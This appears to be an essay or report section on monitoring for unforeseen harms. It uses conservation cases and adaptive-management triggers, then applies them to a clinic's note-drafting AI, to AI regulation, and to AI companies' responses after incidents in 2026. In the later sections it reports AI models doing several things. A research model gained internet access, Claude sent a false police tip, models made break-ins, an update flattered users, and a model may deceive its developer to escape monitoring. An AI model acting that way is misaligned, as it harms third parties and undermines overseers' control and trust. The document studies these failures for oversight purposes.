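Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012), in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, trace what happened between the first warnings and the last call.

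| Date | What people knew | What the Australian government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Numbers were falling | Listed the bat as endangered |
| 2005 | Two scientific societies warned the environment minister that the decline was continuing | Provided some money to investigate |
| 2006 | Numbers had fallen by more than 80% since 1994, and scientists urged the minister to capture the remaining bats | Changed the listing to critically endangered |
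| January 2009 | As few as 20 bats remained, and scientists expected extinction by June without a rescue | Proposed a breeding trial on a similar species, then set up an expert group |
| June 2009 | The expert group recommended capture | Agreed on 1 July |
| August 2009 | Searchers found one bat and could not catch it | Announced in September that the rescue had failed |

Nobody established why the bats were dying, though invasive species and perhaps a disease probably contributed. Martin and colleagues accept that extinction may have been unavoidable, but they object that the government went on monitoring and never made a decision. In 2006 it could have started a captive colony, studied the threats for the sake of the island's other species, or openly given up and spent the money elsewhere.

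The bat's recovery plan contained a trigger for action. Only five of 122 Australian recovery plans for threatened animals had one. But the action it triggered was the 2006 change in legal status, which did not help the bats.

Martin and colleagues contrast the pipistrelle with the orange-bellied parrot. In March 2010 the parrot's recovery team, a standing group of scientists, land managers, officials and volunteers, found that the wild population would probably die out within three to five years. The team decided to take more birds into captivity and started within a day. It had both the knowledge and the authority to act, whereas the people who knew most about the pipistrelle had to persuade senior officials.

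The comparison makes the parrot's team look somewhat better than it should. About 170 parrots were already in captivity, so catching a few more was a much smaller step than founding a colony from the last 20 bats. Martin and colleagues also drew on their own work with the two species, and Lumsden, one of the group, had called for the bat's rescue. But their explanation fits other cases. Officials in Hawaii delayed capturing a bird called the po'ouli until only three were left, and it also died out.

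### When more monitoring only postpones a decision

More data are useful for a decision only if some possible result would change it. McDonald-Madden, Baxter and colleagues (2010), in *Monitoring does not always count*, turn this principle into a decision tree. In simplified form, managers would ask:

1. What is the objective, in terms that someone can measure?
2. Do we understand the threat and the possible responses? If not, research on those should come before tracking the decline.
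3. Does the best response depend on the current state of the system? If so, and we know which response suits each state, we should monitor the state.
4. If the state makes no difference, do we know which response is best? If so, we should act. If not, and we have time and money for several rounds, we should try responses and monitor the results.
5. If we lack the time or an affordable way to measure the results, which response looks best on what we know now? We should choose it and go ahead.

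The Florida scrub jay, for example, needs scrub between one and two metres high. Managers know to burn scrub that has grown too tall, so they can tell when to act by measuring its height. But nobody understood why the number of killer whales off western Canada had fallen between 1995 and 2001, so McDonald-Madden and colleagues would look for the cause before doing more counts there.

Applying the second question mechanically could also have led to the pipistrelle's extinction. Its managers did not understand the threat, and they funded research into it, among other things, while the bats disappeared. A captive colony would have protected the bats from whatever was killing them on the island. Managers facing an unexplained decline should therefore also ask whether any response would help regardless of the cause. McDonald-Madden and colleagues do warn against delaying action just because knowledge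 is imperfect.

The clinics face the same choice over recorded drinking, which has fallen from 4% of visits to 3%. Another month of totals would only confirm a fall they have already established. If the fall is due to missing records rather than less drinking, doctors are leaving about 1,000 cases of heavy drinking out of the notes every month. Doctors could pause the audio recording, ask each patient about alcohol and write down the answer by hand. That should help whether the software is omitting the subject or patients are avoiding it in front of a microphone. At half a minute a visit, it would take about 830 hours of doctors' time a month, or 50 minutes for each missing case. The group may decide that this is too much time, but it already has the information it needs to make that decision.

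The decision tree does not cover open-ended monitoring. McDonald-Madden and colleagues knew of no rigorous method for judging a programme when the threats are not known in advance. Wintle and colleagues' formula addresses this problem. Some monitoring informs no immediate decision but helps people act later. Mongabay's *Conservation collects more data than ever* (2026) describes a paper that gives fifteen reasons to monitor, including securing funding and building public support. But without a defined purpose, a programme may continue mainly because it has always existed.

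### The parts of a trigger

*Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011) defines a trigger as a commitment, negotiated in advance, that specifies what an agency will do if monitoring shows a particular result. This settles part of the decision before anyone knows who will lose by it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of trigger: red marks a legal limit, yellow calls for more protection or slower development, and green lets development proceed.

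The clinics' existing trigger for unedited drafts has no deadline, and it does not say what happens if the medical director does nothing. A fuller version might read:

| Part | The clinics' trigger for unread drafts |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of drafts that doctors at one clinic sign unedited in a month |
| Value | More than 90% |
| Action | Two doctors from other clinics check 60 of the unedited notes for errors, which takes about ten hours, and the director decides what to change |
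| Owner | The medical director, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | Results within 21 days of the end of the month, and a decision within another seven |
| Default if nobody decides | Doctors at that clinic must confirm the diagnosis, medicines and allergies one by one before they can sign |

According to *Decision-making triggers, adaptive management, and natural resources law and planning* (2012), the hardest question is where to set the trigger value. Some groups want triggers set more cautiously because the environment has already deteriorated by the time anyone takes a baseline. The clinics have no baseline for this indicator, since there were no drafts before the software. If doctors sign 40% of drafts unedited in the first months, a trigger at 90% would allow a rise of 50 percentage points before anyone had to respond. The group could add a yellow trigger at 65%, at which the director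 would ask a few doctors what has changed.

Triggers can work well for routine decisions. At Ekati, a diamond mine in Canada's Northwest Territories, sightings of caribou and signals from their radio collars raise the alert level on the mine's roads. The Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) says that in 2024 the mine delayed traffic for wildlife 51 times, losing 104 hours of equipment time, and briefly closed roads or stopped work 81 times. Vehicles were still involved in two caribou deaths that year, the first since the mine opened. Without a comparison, nobody can say how many deaths the closures prevented.

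A trigger is of little use if the organisation can ignore it, as officials did with the thresholds at Glen Canyon. In the eight cases that Nie and Schultz reviewed, some agencies made detailed, binding commitments, while others promised only to consider a range of measures. Agencies can make their own promises enforceable, but they tend to prefer to keep their discretion. Nie and Schultz recommend setting enforceable actions with fixed timelines, and agreeing at the outset who will design, carry out, interpret and pay for the monitoring.

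Most of the eight cases were also closer to contingency planning than to adaptive management, because the agencies planned to respond to a bad result without necessarily learning what had caused it. That is a weakness if the problem is likely to return, but it can be an advantage in an emergency, when an agency may have to act before it understands the cause.

### A trigger for an effect nobody has named

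A trigger for unread drafts is easy to write because someone has already thought of that effect. For an effect nobody has thought of, the group can use the lack of an explanation as the trigger. It would commit to reviewing any persistent, unexplained change by a fixed date and specify what happens if no one reaches a decision.

The trigger for action should not depend on knowing the cause. In 14 of 34 documented cases in which people monitored a species until it died out locally or entirely, the cause remained unknown.

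| Part | The clinics' trigger for an unexplained change |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Every figure the group tracks each month, and the notes that staff send in |
| Value | A figure outside its normal range two months running, or the same observation from three clinics in one month |
| Action | Investigate, starting with the cheapest checks, and record either a cause or the fact that nobody has found one |
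| Owner | The head of monitoring opens the review, and the medical director decides what to do |
| Deadline | 30 days, which the director may extend once by another 30 |
| Default if nobody decides | After 30 days without a decision or an extension, the group accepts no software updates except security fixes. After 60 days, it switches the software off for a month at ten clinics chosen by lot |

The final default protects some patients while testing whether the software is responsible. If the software saves two minutes a visit, doctors would lose about 830 hours by switching it off at the clinics the default covers. That loss is large enough to make the director want to decide before the deadline, but much smaller than the loss from withdrawing the software from all 40 clinics. A default that causes no loss, such as "continue monitoring", would give nobody a reason to decide.

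The normal range needs to be set carefully, because too many false alarms would make people ignore the rule. With 200 figures and a 5% false alarm rate for each, chance alone would still trigger about six reviews a year. At 20 hours each, they would take 120 hours, a third of the time set aside for open-ended monitoring. Lowering the rate to 2% would reduce the false reviews to about one a year, but it would also make the rule slower to detect real changes. A change with a 64% chance of being flagged in two consecutive checks at the 5% rate would be flagged in both just under half the time at the 2% rate.

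A director could also avoid the default by accepting a convenient explanation. To make this harder, the group could require every explanation to include a prediction. If the director blames a busy winter for the fall in recorded drinking, the figure should return to about 4% by early summer. If it doesn't, the review reopens with the 60-day deadline already past, so the ten clinics switch the software off.

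This trigger works only for changes that someone measures or reports, and people must still decide how much harm is acceptable. If Australia had applied a similar rule to the pipistrelle, with captive breeding as the default after 2006, officials could still have cancelled the rescue, but only openly and in writing.

### Who should do the monitoring

| Who monitors | Main advantage | Main weakness |
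|---|---|---|
| The organisation behind the project | It has the records and can change the project quickly | It pays for any bad news |
| A regulator | It can order changes and compare many projects | It may lack staff, or depend on what the organisation reports |
| An independent body | It can criticise both of the others in public | It may have no power to order anything, and someone has to fund it |

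The Ekati mine has had all three. The Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency dates from the mine's approval in the 1990s. Its chair, Anne Wilson, recalls that people reviewing the mine's potential effects in 1994 accepted that "we didn't know what we didn't know".

The agency's powers come from the *Environmental Agreement* (1997) between Canada, the Northwest Territories and the mine's first owner, BHP Diamonds. Four Indigenous groups each appoint one of its seven directors. The company and the two governments jointly choose the other three, who may not be their employees. The agency's budget was 450,000 Canadian dollars in each of its first two years, and the company paid 350,000 of that. After that, the company had to provide all the core funding. If the company and the agency could not agree on a budget, the governments would try to help, and if that failed, the matter would go to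 formal dispute resolution.

The agency reviews the mine's monitoring, keeps a public library of the data and takes part in regulatory hearings. It can't issue orders, but the company and both governments must give it written reasons when they reject a recommendation. The agency can also ask the responsible federal minister to declare one of the mine's environmental plans inadequate, in which case the company has 60 days to revise the plan or defend it.

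The agency's latest annual report gives a mixed picture of its influence. After the agency complained that there were too few inspections, the territorial government agreed to return to about 12 a year. The following year, inspectors carried out seven under the mine's water licence and three under its land permits.

The agency had less success with the fish. The company's own sampling showed that mercury was rising in lake trout downstream of the mine, and almost all the trout exceeded the level set for checking whether people could safely eat them. The cause was uncertain, because trout in a lake that received no waste water were also high in mercury. Selenium, which the agency links to the mine, was building up in whitefish, and the fish seemed to be producing fewer eggs. The company argued that high selenium levels in whitefish livers were no cause for concern because local Indigenous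 people do not eat the livers, but this does not address the apparent drop in egg production. The agency asked the company to test the eggs in 2026 instead of waiting for the next scheduled sampling in 2030.

According to the agency, the federal fisheries department had no meaningful comments on these results. The agency also knew of no formal response by regulators to the growing number of breaches of the mine's water licence. This is the agency's account, and regulators might describe their work more favourably. Still, it shows the limits of a body that can only advise. The agency publicised the problem and proposed a specific test, but others had to decide whether to act.

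The agency itself may not last much longer. In July, *Receiver appointed to oversee winding down of Ekati diamond mine in N.W.T* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that a court-supervised sale had found no way to keep the mine running. By October the two governments were considering whether to end the agreement and close the agency (Blake, *NWT and Ottawa consider shutting down Ekati watchdog*, 2026). *Ekati watchdog holds annual meeting amid uncertainty* (Blake, 2026) describes a November meeting that could be the agency's last. The agency's director, Marc Casas, pointed out that the agreement requires the agency to exist until the clean-up is complete. The territorial government now manages the clean-up and is under pressure to limit its cost, which Casas considers a reason to keep an independent check. He has an obvious interest in the outcome, but his argument is sound, because an independent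 body is most useful when the organisation it watches has a new reason to save money.

The clinics are too small to need an agency like Ekati's, but they could copy two of its features. They could appoint a panel of a patient, a nurse and an outside statistician to read every review, and require the medical director to answer the panel's recommendations in writing within 30 days. They could improve on the Ekati arrangement by putting three years of the panel's funding into a separate account before the launch, so that nobody could save money by closing the panel after an awkward finding.

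### Which laws mention unforeseen effects

Many laws require monitoring, but few require anyone to look for effects that nobody forecast. The 2001 directive on genetically modified crops does, by requiring general surveillance. The table compares other environmental laws with the newer rules for AI.

| Law or commitment | Does it name unforeseen effects? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive on plans and programmes, 2001, Article 10 | Yes | Governments monitor significant environmental effects, partly to find unforeseen harm early |
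| EU directive amending the rules on EIA, 2014 | Only in its introductory text | Governments set procedures for monitoring a project's significant harmful effects |
| Canada's Impact Assessment Act, 2019 | No | Follow-up checks the accuracy of the assessment and whether protective measures work |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | No | Developers of high-risk systems collect data on performance throughout the system's life |
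| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Developers of high-risk systems report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | No | Developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents |
| US commitments on outside auditors, 2026 | Not in the terms announced | Six companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

The directive on plans and programmes covers documents such as a region's transport or waste plan. Article 10 requires governments to monitor the effects of such a plan, partly "to identify at an early stage unforeseen adverse effects" and be able to respond. The duty is weak in practice. The European Commission's 2003 guidance interprets "unforeseen" mainly to mean that a forecast got the size of an effect wrong or that circumstances changed after the assessment, and it says the directive does not necessarily require a government to change its plan after a bad finding. In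 its 2017 review, the Commission reported that member states generally could not show how often they monitored particular plans.

Article 10 also lets governments rely on existing monitoring where appropriate. This saves money, but existing programmes measure what their founders wanted to track. The same problem limited their use for monitoring genetically modified crops. So a law can require people to look for unforeseen effects without giving them measurements that could reveal any.

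The 2014 amendments extended monitoring to individual projects. Their introductory text lists finding unforeseen significant harm as one purpose of monitoring, but the binding article refers only to significant harmful effects. A company could satisfy the article by monitoring only the effects predicted in its own assessment. Canada's act has the same gap, because checking an assessment's accuracy starts from its forecasts. The minister may also require an adaptive management plan, but this would help only if the plan included monitoring beyond those forecasts.

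Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect data that allow them to check whether the systems still comply with the law. A separate article requires them to use these data to evaluate other risks that may arise. This comes close to a duty to look for unforeseen effects, but applies only to effects that appear in the data. Organisations that deploy a high-risk system must monitor it according to the developer's instructions, so they may look only for problems the developer expects.

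Article 73 covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it, but 10 days for a death and 2 for a widespread breach or disrupted infrastructure. They have to report only once they find it at least reasonably likely that the system caused the incident. The 100 worse decisions a month at the clinics might never be reported, because no single patient's case would give developers reason to suspect the software.

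Neither article will have much practical effect for some time. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Software that only drafts visit notes may not count as high-risk even then.

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage in a single incident. All developers of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if that materially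 raises the risk of catastrophe, but leaves out gradual changes such as doctors ceasing to read drafts. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. Their reports could reveal problems that the incident reporting rules don't cover.

The most recent American measure is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors could start work before the standards exist. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its procedures would have missed most of the effects that no one predicted, but one who could choose which records to search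 might find some.

Under both the AI Act and SB 53, the time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns of it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover Claude's false tip to the police and nine more to report it. If such rules had applied, only the nine days would have counted. A developer could therefore avoid missing a deadline by not searching its records for incidents.

### What AI companies changed after the incidents of 2026

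OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

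Those 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order to halt. A fast halt limits the damage from a model that is breaking into a computer system, but only if someone notices the break-in. It would have made little difference in the case of the false tip, which nobody noticed at the time.

OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It now requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before public release. A safety case can help with unpredicted effects because it makes a company state its assumptions, such as that a test environment has no internet connection, so that someone can check them. But an argument that covers every known danger may still miss a serious one that nobody has thought of. A good safety case would therefore state how the company would find out if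 the argument was wrong, and how likely its monitoring is to detect a problem nobody listed.

Anthropic responded to its own incidents by suspending live internet access in all internal evaluations. This protects outsiders immediately, whatever the reason a model misbehaves. But it also makes the tests less like real use. Testers can't see how a model would behave on live websites, so some surprises may first appear when customers use it. Anthropic will need realistic copies of websites, or closely supervised access to live ones, to avoid that.

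Both companies acted within weeks of learning about these problems, far faster than the Australian government did for the pipistrelle. Their changes mostly concern what models do during training and testing, and do not help anyone discover how a released product is changing its users' work.

### Whether liability and reputation are enough

Some people argue that organisations need no special duty to look for unpredicted effects, because organisations that cause harm may face lawsuits and lose customers. The cases involving AI companies give this argument some support. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the update that flattered users, and Anthropic fixed Claude Code after customers complained and some cancelled. Fear of bad publicity does not stop every company from looking, since Anthropic also searched its own records for break-ins and published what it found.

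The argument is weaker for effects that outsiders are unlikely to discover. Suppose the company that makes the note-writing assistant could find and fix a hidden fault for $1 million, and would lose $5 million if someone else exposed it. If the chance of exposure is 90%, not looking has an expected cost of $4.5 million, so the company should look. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is only $500,000, and a company that cared only about money would not look unless exposure would cost it more than $10 million.

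People harmed by an unpredicted effect often cannot tell that an AI system contributed. If medical software leads to 100 worse decisions a month, a patient harmed by one of them has no way of knowing that the software played a part. Looking for such effects can also increase a company's legal risk, because a lawyer can later ask why it knew about a problem and did not act sooner. An organisation may therefore prefer a narrow monitoring programme even if it does not intend to hide anything. At the Ekati diamond mine in Canada, the company stopped measuring dust near a new pit in 2023, and the monitoring agency had to ask it to start again before mining resumed there.

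Liability also fails if the company can't pay. At the end of 2024, the government of the Northwest Territories held about 327 million Canadian dollars as security for closing and cleaning up the Ekati diamond mine, so when the owner became insolvent, the public did not have to rely on suing it. A young AI company may have far too little money to cover the harm its product could cause, and its customers usually hold no such deposit. Compulsory insurance could serve the same purpose, although insurers would find it hard to price an effect nobody has described.

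Larger penalties would strengthen the incentive to fix known problems, but they might make companies more reluctant to discover new ones. A better approach is to require companies to search for problems and penalise those that do not search properly. A regulator or customer could test the search by planting examples of problems, and could treat a company that finds and promptly reports a real problem more leniently than one that missed it through neglect.

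The clinic group could write this into its contract before it buys the software. The company would search its logs every six months, and an outsider would plant ten invented faults among the test records before each search. If the company found fewer than five, it would pay for an independent search. If it reported a real fault within ten days of finding it, the group would waive contractual penalties, but patients would keep all their rights to compensation. These terms would give the company a financial reason to look for problems that neither side had thought of when they signed.
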